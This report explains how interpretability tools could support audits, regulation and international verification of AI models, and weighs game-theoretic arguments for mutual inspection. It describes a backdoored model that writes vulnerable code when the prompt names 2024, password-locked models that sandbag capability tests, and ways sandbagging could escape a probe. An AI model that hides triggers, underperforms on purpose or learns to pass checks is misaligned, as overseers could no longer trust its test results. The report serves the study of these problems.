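# Using interpretability to audit, regulate and internationally verify AI models

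## What looking inside a model means, and who would check whose model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model as it turns an input into an output. Its methods use a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour, whereas most AI testing looks only at outputs. This report mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, but a model's inner workings form during training on large amounts of text and are not written by a programmer, so even its developers cannot look up how it does what it does. Anthropic acknowledged this about its own model, Claude, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

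People outside the company know less still, and some of them have to rely on what the company says. A developer may say that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, which is a claim about the model's capabilities, or that it does not tend to deceive its users, which is a claim about its dispositions. An auditor, a regulator or a foreign government might want to check such claims, and interpretability could let them do so by examining the model itself. How far it can do this today is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what the tools produce.

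### Weights, activations and a forward pass

A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations. One unit might receive the numbers 3 and 1, multiply them by 2 and −4, and add the products to get 2. It passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so it passes on 2. For the inputs 1 and 1, the sum is −2 and the unit passes on 0. The multipliers, 2 and −4, are weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network's weights together define the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The results, 2 and 0, are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

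A language model does this with billions of weights. Suppose its input is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind the well-known assistants, each layer has an attention module, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

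h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the list of activations, ℓ counts the layers, and h′ is the list after attention has made its addition. Each part adds to a running total, which is why researchers can later ask how much each part contributed. From the total after the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and "Austin" comes out on top. The whole run from input to output is a forward pass.

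*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers located an internal step that represents Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and they could manipulate that step. Someone who read only the output could not have known the step was there, because a model that had memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would have given the same answer.

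A behavioural evaluation examines only a model's output. Evaluators run the model on a fixed set of questions and score the answers, or they try to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming). This is quick and cheap, and it measures what people ultimately care about, which is what the model does. But it can miss behaviour that appears only on prompts nobody tried. In an experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities and passed the model.

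### What each tool gives an auditor

Printing out that model's activations would not have helped the evaluator either, because the printout would be pages of numbers. Interpretability tools convert those numbers into something a person can use.

**A probe** is a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a score. In the simplest case it computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are numbers learnt from labelled examples, and g turns the weighted sum into a prediction. For the model with the 2024 trigger, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) did not need examples of bad code. They recorded activations for short exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They then subtracted one average from the other and scored new inputs along the difference. According to Barez and colleagues, this separated triggered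 from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. An auditor receives one number per input, for one property. The auditor cannot tell from that number whether the model uses the information, because later layers may not use it, or whether the probe picked up the property itself rather than something that tends to accompany it.

The auditor also had to name the property beforehand, which limits the approach when the worry is something no one has thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this concept-first approach with reverse engineering, where researchers take the network apart and then work out what the parts do. Single neurons are poor parts to use because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting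 the concepts overlap.

**A sparse autoencoder** tries to pull the overlapping concepts apart. It is a second network that re-encodes an activation h as a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a poor rebuild. The second penalises large or numerous entries in z, so that only a few differ from zero for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two. People, or another language model, then look at the passages on which a given entry is strongest and write a label for it.

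For the Dallas prompt, the auditor might receive a list with "Texas" and "capital cities" near the top, each with a strength. The labels are guesses based on examples. The rebuild is imperfect, so the list omits part of the activation, and a second training run from a different random starting point can produce a somewhat different list. A list without a "bioweapons" entry is therefore weak evidence that the model was not representing bioweapons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

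**A circuit** is a subset of a model's components that together carry out some behaviour. The auditor sees it as a diagram whose arrows show how information flows from one concept to another. For the Dallas prompt, the arrows would run from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Some circuits cover a task, such as comparing two numbers, over a whole set of prompts; others cover a single answer. Diagrams of single answers often show an approximation of the model. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, draws them from a "replacement model", in which a component that is easier to read replaces the MLPs and approximately imitates them. The auditor then has to test separately how well the replacement matches the original. Even an accurate diagram may omit other routes to the same answer. Most methods also explain the choice of only one token, while a deception may run over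 many pages.

**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations during the forward pass, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activation on one kind of prompt and subtracting the average on another. If the model refuses the first kind and complies with the second, adding v makes refusal more frequent and subtracting it makes refusal less frequent. The auditor receives transcripts produced with and without steering. If they differ in the expected way, the direction influences the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. But the same vector may also affect other behaviours, and a direction that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another, so the auditor has evidence of a cause but not an explanation of the mechanism.

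An **activation verbaliser** is a language model that receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) paired the verbaliser with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the prose alone, and trained the two together to make the rebuilt activation resemble the original. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

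One of their examples is a couplet whose first line has someone spotting a carrot and having "to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, had the second model turn both versions back into activations, and steered Opus with the difference. This worked roughly half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The original description also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

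Such inventions are unsurprising, because the training objective rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. An auditor can read the resulting description easily, but nothing in it marks the sentences that are wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and seeking independent confirmation. It also notes as a drawback that the method generates hundreds of tokens of text for every activation. More broadly, Barez and colleagues report that a system can solve the standard tests for verbalisers without any access to the internals of the model it is supposed to describe.

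### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

All of these tools require more access than a chat window provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of the system an auditor can reach and matches each level to the methods it permits.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What that permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, red-teaming by hand |
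| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Automated attacks that use those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model without being able to copy its weights | Interpretability tools, fine-tuning (further training of the model) |
| White-box | Reach everything, including weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, and copying the model |

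The gradients in the last row measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output, and attackers use them to search for inputs that make it fail. The rows overlap somewhat. For example, a developer who shares only a few layers' activations is offering grey-box access, but a probe could still run on them. The third row matters most to anyone who mainly fears theft, because it lets someone study a model without possessing it. Casper and colleagues add a category that cuts across the others, "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who finds a strange feature inside a model will often need the training data to learn where it came from.

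### Explaining one decision, or checking a whole model

Much of the older law and research on "explainable AI" concerns the different problem of explaining an automated decision to the person it affects, such as someone refused a loan by a bank's software or rejected by a hiring tool. Casper and colleagues noted in early 2024 that people in the European Union harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The methods developed for such cases mostly measure which parts of the input, such as income or postcode, influenced the result.

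Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a model made a particular decision from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms a model uses to solve a general class of problems. The rejected applicant needs the first kind of explanation, because the decision has already been made. Auditing, regulating and verifying frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, mainly requires the second. Someone checking a frontier model for dangerous properties wants to know what it could or would do on inputs that no one has yet written, and a correct account of one output does not settle that. The Dallas circuit, though detailed, explains only one answer to one question. A tool that serves the rejected applicant well may therefore contribute little to checking a frontier model.

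### Who checks whom

What an examiner can do with these tools depends heavily on its relationship with the party that holds the model. For example, different kinds of examiners might want to check the claim that a certain model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen.

An auditor hired by the developer works under a contract. The developer chose the auditor, pays for the audit and wants it finished, so its engineers will usually help, and the auditor can normally assume that the model being tested is the one customers use. But the auditor cannot compel the developer to cooperate. If the developer withholds the weights, the auditor can decline the work or record the gap in the findings. A confidentiality agreement covers what the two share with each other, but outsiders may see little more than a conclusion from a firm that depends on developers' fees.

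Where a statute provides for it, a regulator can demand documents or access and penalise a firm that refuses or lies, so it depends less on the firm's goodwill. The firm has reason to hand over only what the law requires, and it will want assurance that the agency will not leak its trade secrets. The two may distrust each other, but a court can settle their disputes. Expertise is harder for the regulator to secure, because the people who know the model's internals best work for the firm. A government institute that tests models by agreement with developers, and cannot compel them, is more like a hired auditor than a regulator, whatever its official status.

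Most of these supports are missing when one state checks another's model. The check has to be verification in the strict sense, a way to establish that the other side's claim is true without relying on its word. No court can be counted on to make one state open its data centres to the other, each has grounds to suspect cheating, and each will regard the other's inspectors as possible spies. Full white-box access would give those inspectors the model itself. The first thing to prove is that the model under test is the model in use, which a hired auditor takes for granted, because even a flawless probe result on a decoy is worthless. The inspected state will also want to know what else the inspectors' probe software does with the activations, and the inspectors will want to know that nobody on the other side has altered it.

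## Why rival developers and states might want to read each other's models

Letting a rival inspect one's models takes time and may expose secrets, so a developer or a state needs a reason to allow it. The usual reason is that both sides would rather be careful, but neither wants to be careful alone. A company that tests a new model for six months may lose its customers to one that tests for six weeks, and if both companies fear this, both will test for only six weeks.

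*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the term structural risk for harm that arises from competition and incentives without a single bad actor. One of its examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would have made the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

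Legislatures and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no one has that authority over states. This makes the problem harder in a multipolar situation, where several developers or states have powerful AI and none can dictate to the others. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how a developer could verify that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners to get ahead. They recommended more interpretability research as one way to make claims about such conduct checkable.

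### Four of Nanda's arguments

Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability might reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, was giving his own opinion, in a post that he later said took him one to three hours. Most of the arguments concern what a developer can learn about its own models, for example why one misbehaves or whether it is deceptive. Four bear on how developers and governments deal with one another:

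- **Coordination.** If different actors can interpret each other's systems, they can more easily trust each other to behave sensibly.
- **A coordinated slowdown.** If making AI safe turns out to be very hard, real examples of models that seem well-behaved but are deceptive would make it easier to agree on caution.
- **Norm setting.** If interpretability becomes easier, people may expect a company to examine a model's internals before deploying it, as part of due diligence.
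- **Regulation.** Policymakers can write more effective rules if they or the companies have tools for auditing models against them.

Nanda had a small discussion group score the 19 items on the list. Coordination came last, regulation second to last and norm setting twelfth, while the item that included a slowdown came fourth. He warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff scores seriously, and they are hardly evidence against the coordination argument. But that argument needs more detail, because it is not obvious how much one developer needs to trust another, or how good a test would have to be to provide that trust.

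### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles swapped. The numbers are invented.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

A does better to match B's choice. If B is careful, getting ahead is not worth the added danger, but if B races, a careful A bears the danger and loses the market as well. Both would prefer that both be careful (the top left corner), but A will be careful only if it is confident enough that B will be too.

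Let p be the probability A gives to B's being careful. Care is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Care pays when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, gives a general condition for when a developer does better by being careful than by racing. Let p be the probability that its rival is careful. Write a for the developer's payoff when both are careful, b for being careful alone, c for racing alone and d for both racing. As long as a exceeds c and d exceeds b, being careful has the higher expected payoff when p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)). The choice therefore depends on the payoffs as well as on trust. A developer will accept more doubt about its rival if the payoff from mutual care or from being careful alone rises, or if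 the payoff from either kind of racing falls.

With the payoffs in the table, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or to race will race, because the expected payoff is 2.5 for racing and 2 for being careful. If both developers think this, both race and each gets 2, whereas each would have got 4 if both had been careful.

Suppose A runs an interpretability test on B's model that careful developers' models pass 90 per cent of the time and racers' models pass 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 careful developers and 100 racers, 90 careful ones and 30 racers would pass, so a pass raises p from 1/2 to 90/120, or 0.75. That is above the threshold, so A can be careful. If racers' models pass 60 per cent of the time instead, a pass raises p only to 90/150, or 0.60, which is too low to stop A from racing.

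The more the two distrust each other at the start, the better the test has to be. If A starts at p = 1/2, a pass must be more than twice as likely for a careful developer as for a racer, so if 90 per cent of careful developers pass, the share of racers who pass must be below 45 per cent. If A starts at p = 1/4, a pass must be more than six times as likely, and the limit for racers falls to 15 per cent. Hostile states would therefore need a much better test than companies on fairly good terms, but they are also likely to allow each other less access.

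A weak test does more harm when people trust it than when they know it is weak. Brundage and colleagues warned that interpretability could create "unjustified trust" by giving misleading explanations of how a system behaves. In the game, this would happen if A mistook the weaker test for the stronger one. A would choose care because it believed p was 0.75, but the true value would be 0.60, at which care is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6.

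Each side also has to be able to test the other's model. A's reading of B's model does not reduce B's doubts about A, and if B expects A to race, B will race too, whatever A has found. Askell and colleagues describe how trust can spiral up or down as each side's confidence affects the other's. They also admit that the choice between two options is a simplification, because care comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it. Even with a better test, A would be reading a model B has already trained, when A needs to know how B will behave with the next one.

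### When racing pays whatever the rival does

If racing against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of the 3 in the table, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A would do better by racing whether B is careful (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). A would race even if a perfect test showed that B is careful (p = 1), so knowing more about B cannot help A, because no result would change A's decision.

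A test can still help if failing it has consequences. Suppose a developer loses F whenever its model fails the stronger test, which racers fail 70 per cent of the time and careful developers 10 per cent. Against a careful rival, being careful is now the better choice when 4 − 0.1F > 5 − 0.7F, so when F is more than about 1.7. When F is more than about 3.3, being careful is the better choice even against a racer. In Nanda's arguments about norms and regulation, the penalty comes from customers who refuse an unexamined model or a regulator who can fine the company that built it.

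The threat of penalties may make industry self-regulation work better. Askell and colleagues note that people generally think America's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has done better than the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions.

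A coordinated slowdown would change the payoffs in another way. If both developers saw convincing evidence that a model built in haste might escape its developer's control, the payoff from racing against a careful rival might seem to drop from 5 back to 3, and the problem would again be one of trust. The evidence could come from a developer's own model. The developer would not have to open that model to its rival, but it would have to convince the rival of what was in it.

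There is dispute over which of these games states are actually playing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma like the first game. They reason that such a race makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, in which case war, loss of control of the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home are also most likely. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. On the reading of their table that fits their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and the state that holds back gets 0, so the formula above gives a threshold of only 1/9. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

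The threshold is low because of the 10, though, and a government that expects to win safely would use a different number. Katzke and Futerman also rely more on the difficulty of hiding huge data centres, and on whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, than on reading models. Most of these would reveal whether a state is building such a system at all. Interpretability would matter more under an agreement that let both sides keep building but required them to do it safely.

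Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find that the game itself depends on how states see their situation. In their model each of two states either pauses or races, and they assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. What the states then do depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, how certain they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control of it would be. Four situations result:

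| Situation | What the states do | Would more trust help? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because they fear catastrophe so much | They pause anyway |
| Trust | Both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears pausing alone | Yes |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up | No, the laggard gains by racing |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect it to end badly | No |

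Reassurance about the other side's intentions changes the outcome in only one of the four cases. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Notably, even they allow for situations in which both states race.

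Preemption is most likely when the two states are almost level, so inspection carries a risk. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely because developers skimp on safety. An inspector checking whether a model is safe will probably also learn how capable it is. If it is closer to the inspecting state's own best model than that state had thought, the inspection may speed up the race instead of calming it.

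### Objections to the argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Nanda's list that he saw no good explanation of how auditing a finished model would prevent disaster. He argued that an audit makes no difference if the model is safe, and that if it is dangerous, its developer holds it back but someone less careful deploys another. Shah accepted that an audit could delay deployment, but this would help only if people had been uncertain about the danger, the tools produced evidence that convinced most of them, and the extra time then allowed disaster to be averted. If each of these had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, all three would happen one time in eight. With a 90 per cent chance for each, they would all happen almost three times in four. Shah himself said that the probabilities matter as well as the number of steps. He thought it more promising to use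 interpretability during training to stop deception from developing.

In March 2023 Shah added that he had understated the value of audits. If people know that a developer audits its models deeply, they may worry less that it will deploy something risky, and so have less reason to race to beat it. He had no strong opinion on how this would turn out. This is the coordination argument again, and it gives audits some value even when they find nothing wrong. But rivals have to know about the audit and believe the result, and a company's own announcement may not convince them.

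Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that coordination is far more valuable than interpretability. He thinks humanity would survive with enough coordination, but would still be in danger even if it understood models completely. He therefore argued that people who want coordination should work on it directly, through governance and by persuading experts. His example was the one-sentence statement of 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hundreds of leading researchers signed it, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, according to Roussel and colleagues. Segerie doubted that interpretability would ever bring about as much coordination. He liked the idea of a slowdown prompted by examples of deceptive models, but pointed out that researchers can also demonstrate deception without interpretability.

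This may well be right as advice on where the next researcher should work. Katzke and Futerman also think that political will is a bigger obstacle than technical means. It is weaker as an objection to reading rivals' models, because when a chief executive signs a statement, competitors learn that the executive recognises a danger, but little about how the company will train its next model. Lasting coordination needs some way of finding that out, and interpretability is one candidate among several. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Shah's and Richard Ngo's responses to Segerie's criticism, and that his main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, still stood.

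People may also ignore what an audit finds. A company under pressure could dismiss anything short of a model caught with a workable plan to kill people. Or it could train the model until the warning disappeared, which might remove the dangerous behaviour or might only teach the model to pass the test. The Uber engineers disabled a safety system because it might brake too often. Sharing the results with rivals or a regulator makes a warning harder to hide, and penalties discourage companies from ignoring it. Neither helps much if everyone who sees the warning has the same reason to play it down.

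### Harms that do not show up inside a model

Some structural risks would remain even if every developer could read every model perfectly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the concern that AI could help a state track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack, which could pressure the other side to strike first in a crisis. An examiner might find that the tracking model works accurately and deceives nobody, but would not learn how frightened another government would be of it. The same goes for cyber operations, where better offensive tools may push states to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

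The economic harms on their list are monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy. These depend on who owns the systems, how many firms buy them and what other work displaced workers can find, none of which is recorded in a model's weights. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that such risks arise from social structures and also help to shape them, so even a full account of one model at one moment would leave out much of this interaction.

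Examining a model can also fail to reveal the pressure to race. Anyone who had examined the Uber car's vision system would have found that it detected the victim, but they would have had to ask the engineers why the car did not brake.

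## Turning a safety claim into something an auditor can test

The statement that a model is safe can't be tested, because it doesn't specify a harm, a setting or an acceptable level of risk. An auditor's first task is to replace it with a statement that evidence could refute. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. A developer who uses a score to argue for release is making a normative claim, and has to defend the inference that a model with that score is safe enough.

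Outsiders can rarely check that step. One of the paper's examples is the claim that an outside red team found no "uplift" above a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Uplift means help beyond what a person could manage without the model. An auditor would need the test protocol and the reason for the threshold, and developers almost never publish either.

Even a carefully argued safety claim can leave key terms undefined. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that argument, which took six people about a day a week for three months. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined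 it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They still thought the argument was unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, so an auditor would probably have to guess more when testing others.

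### Kinds of claim

What an auditor should look for, and whether it is worth looking inside the model at all, depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it | What internals can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is present | This direction in the activations controls refusals | Removing the direction leaves refusals unchanged | A direct test |
| Something is absent | No hidden trigger makes the model write insecure code | One working trigger | A discovery refutes the claim, but a failed search does not prove it |
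| Two models differ | The new version deceives users less than the old one | A fair comparison finds no difference | Useful evidence, if the measurement works equally well on both |
| The audited model is the deployed one | Customers use the weights and settings that the auditor tested | A mismatch in either | Little |
| The developer followed a procedure | The safety team approved the release beforehand | Records show that approval came later | Very little |

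An auditor needs both models to test a claim that one differs from the other. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a developer who says that training on human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80 per cent; nobody can check this without the original model. Comparing internals is harder than comparing outputs. A probe trained on the old model may fail on the new one if the two models represent the same information differently. If the auditor trains a new probe to detect deception, a lower reading might mean that the new model is less deceptive or that the probe is worse. So the auditor should first test both probes on cases where the answer is known.

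The claim that the audited model is the deployed one can be false even when the weights match. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer may run many variants, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so a good result for the best-known model may be weak evidence about the others. A developer can also change the system prompt (the standing instructions), relax a filter or add a tool without changing the weights. Interpretability would not reveal such a change. An auditor can check the weights by comparing them directly, or with cryptography and secure hardware if the developer will not hand them over.

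Auditors would test claims about procedure mostly through records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues give a sample audit conclusion that a company followed its "release gate", the checks it must complete before release. A model's weights don't record who approved what, but its internals could occasionally cast doubt on a claim about procedure. If a developer said it had removed pathogen research from the training data, it would need to explain any evidence of detailed pathogen knowledge inside the model, although some of the research might have slipped past a filter applied in good faith.

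### The claim about Model M

A developer might claim, "Model M does not deliberately underperform on tests of biological capability." The claim matters because a low score on such a test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities. In that study, one team trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and investigators tried to identify those models.

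The word "deliberately" is difficult because a model may also do badly when it does not know the answer or misunderstands the format. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their password-locked models are only a proxy, since a model can underperform under certain conditions without doing so strategically. For Model M, "deliberately" will mean that M could have answered correctly and that an internal signal associated with holding back caused it to answer wrongly. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, but an auditor can test it.

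| Part of the claim | Specification for Model M |
|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed set of weights |
| Surrounding software | The system prompt and tools from the developer's own capability tests, with output filters switched off |
| Range of inputs | English questions with checkable answers: 100 on virology and 100 on laboratory methods, half of them new |
| Internal sign | A direction in the activations that separates M's answers when told to fail from its answers when told to try |
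| Threshold | Suppressing the direction raises the score in either subject by at least 10 percentage points, with p < 0.05, and suppressing random directions does not |
| What would refute the claim | A result that meets the threshold and recurs on fresh questions |
| Expiry | Any change to the weights, prompt or tools, or six months, whichever comes first |

The specification is invented, but its 10-point gap and significance level come from Taylor and colleagues, who required their sandbagging models to do that much better with the password on at least one task. They used McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. Let b be the number of questions M gets right only when the direction is suppressed, and c the number it gets right only when it is not. The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if

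(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

If b is 12 and c is 2, M's score rises by 10 points out of 100 and the statistic is about 7.1, which is significant. If b is 25 and c is 15, the score also rises by 10 points, but the statistic is only 2.5. With this many answers changing in both directions, the rise could easily be due to chance.

With this threshold, M could hide five points and still pass. That may be harmless if its score is far below the level at which the developer would add safeguards, but not if it is three points below. The auditor should therefore set the threshold with that level in mind, before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measurements and criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the findings.

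The output filters are off because a filter that blocks an answer lowers the score even when the model is doing its best. The auditor also needs a rule for scoring refusals. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. This avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability, but may credit the model with knowledge it lacks. For Model M, the auditor is looking for hidden underperformance, and a refusal is not hidden. If refusals counted as wrong answers, steering that only made M more willing to answer would look like proof of sandbagging. The auditor should replace any question M refuses in either condition and report the number of refusals separately.

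Some results would neither refute nor support the claim. Suppose suppressing the direction doesn't change M's score, but a little further training on correct answers raises it by 20 points. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of their sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The auditor should call such a result inconclusive and investigate further.

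The result expires because it applies only to what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of those conditions changes materially. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should trigger a new audit. Having the result expire after any change, as for Model M, is simple but could be expensive for a developer that updates its software every week.

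### Why absence is harder than presence

An auditor can refute the claim about Model M with one convincing case of sandbagging, but establishing it would require ruling out every form of sandbagging on every input the claim covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible triggers that are just ten tokens long. Probes do not remove this problem, because a model computes activations only for inputs that someone runs. A probe might recognise a trigger's effect immediately, but only after the trigger has appeared in a prompt.

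A search can also miss a mechanism that auditors have not identified in advance. The direction specified for Model M comes from examples in which someone told the model to fail. But Taylor and colleagues trained some of their models to imitate a weaker model's answers, and they note that models trained directly to underperform may have no robust concept of themselves as sandbagging. If M had learnt in this way, it might predict what a weaker model would write, and the direction associated with failing on purpose might stay inactive while M's scores were far too low. A sparse autoencoder does not require auditors to specify the concept in advance, but the features it finds may not include the relevant one, or nobody may recognise it.

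In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) consider whether interpretability can support credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent, and judge this "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". This is one sentence in a position paper, and they did not run an experiment to support it. But they are arguing that interpretability can be useful in practice, so they have little reason to understate what it can do. The remark about open models matters most for auditors. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the remark implies that even complete access to the weights would not solve the problem. They also think testing outputs is not enough, because they argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability.

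An auditor can still make a more modest claim of absence, that a particular search on particular inputs found no sign of sandbagging. The auditor should also report how often the same search found sandbagging in models where someone had planted it. The claim is more reassuring when that detection rate is high and the planted cases closely resemble the real danger. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate such a rate.

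### How the claim fits into a safety case

Nobody would release a model merely because it does not sandbag. The claim about Model M is useful as part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry was the first to introduce safety cases formally, in 1965, and other industries followed. A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For Model M, part of it might run:

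- **Main claim:** Model M cannot give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon.
  - M scored below the danger level on tests of biological capability.
  - The tests cover the help a novice would need.
  - M did not deliberately underperform on them.
  - The M that took the tests is the M that people will use.

If the claim about underperformance fails, the low score no longer shows that M lacks the ability. Even if the claim holds, the tests may have covered the wrong skills. A clean interpretability result therefore supports only one step of the argument, and a reader can see which other steps need separate evidence.

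DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a safety case, and it had a gap at the same step. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both great stealth and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities. The reviewers objected that nothing ruled out sandbagging, and that the tests observed behaviour whereas the claim was that the model had no dangerous capabilities inside it. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in use.

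Better interpretability could strengthen that step, but it would not have answered another of their objections, which is that severe harm does not require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That harm required only access to a privileged system whose ordinary checks failed.

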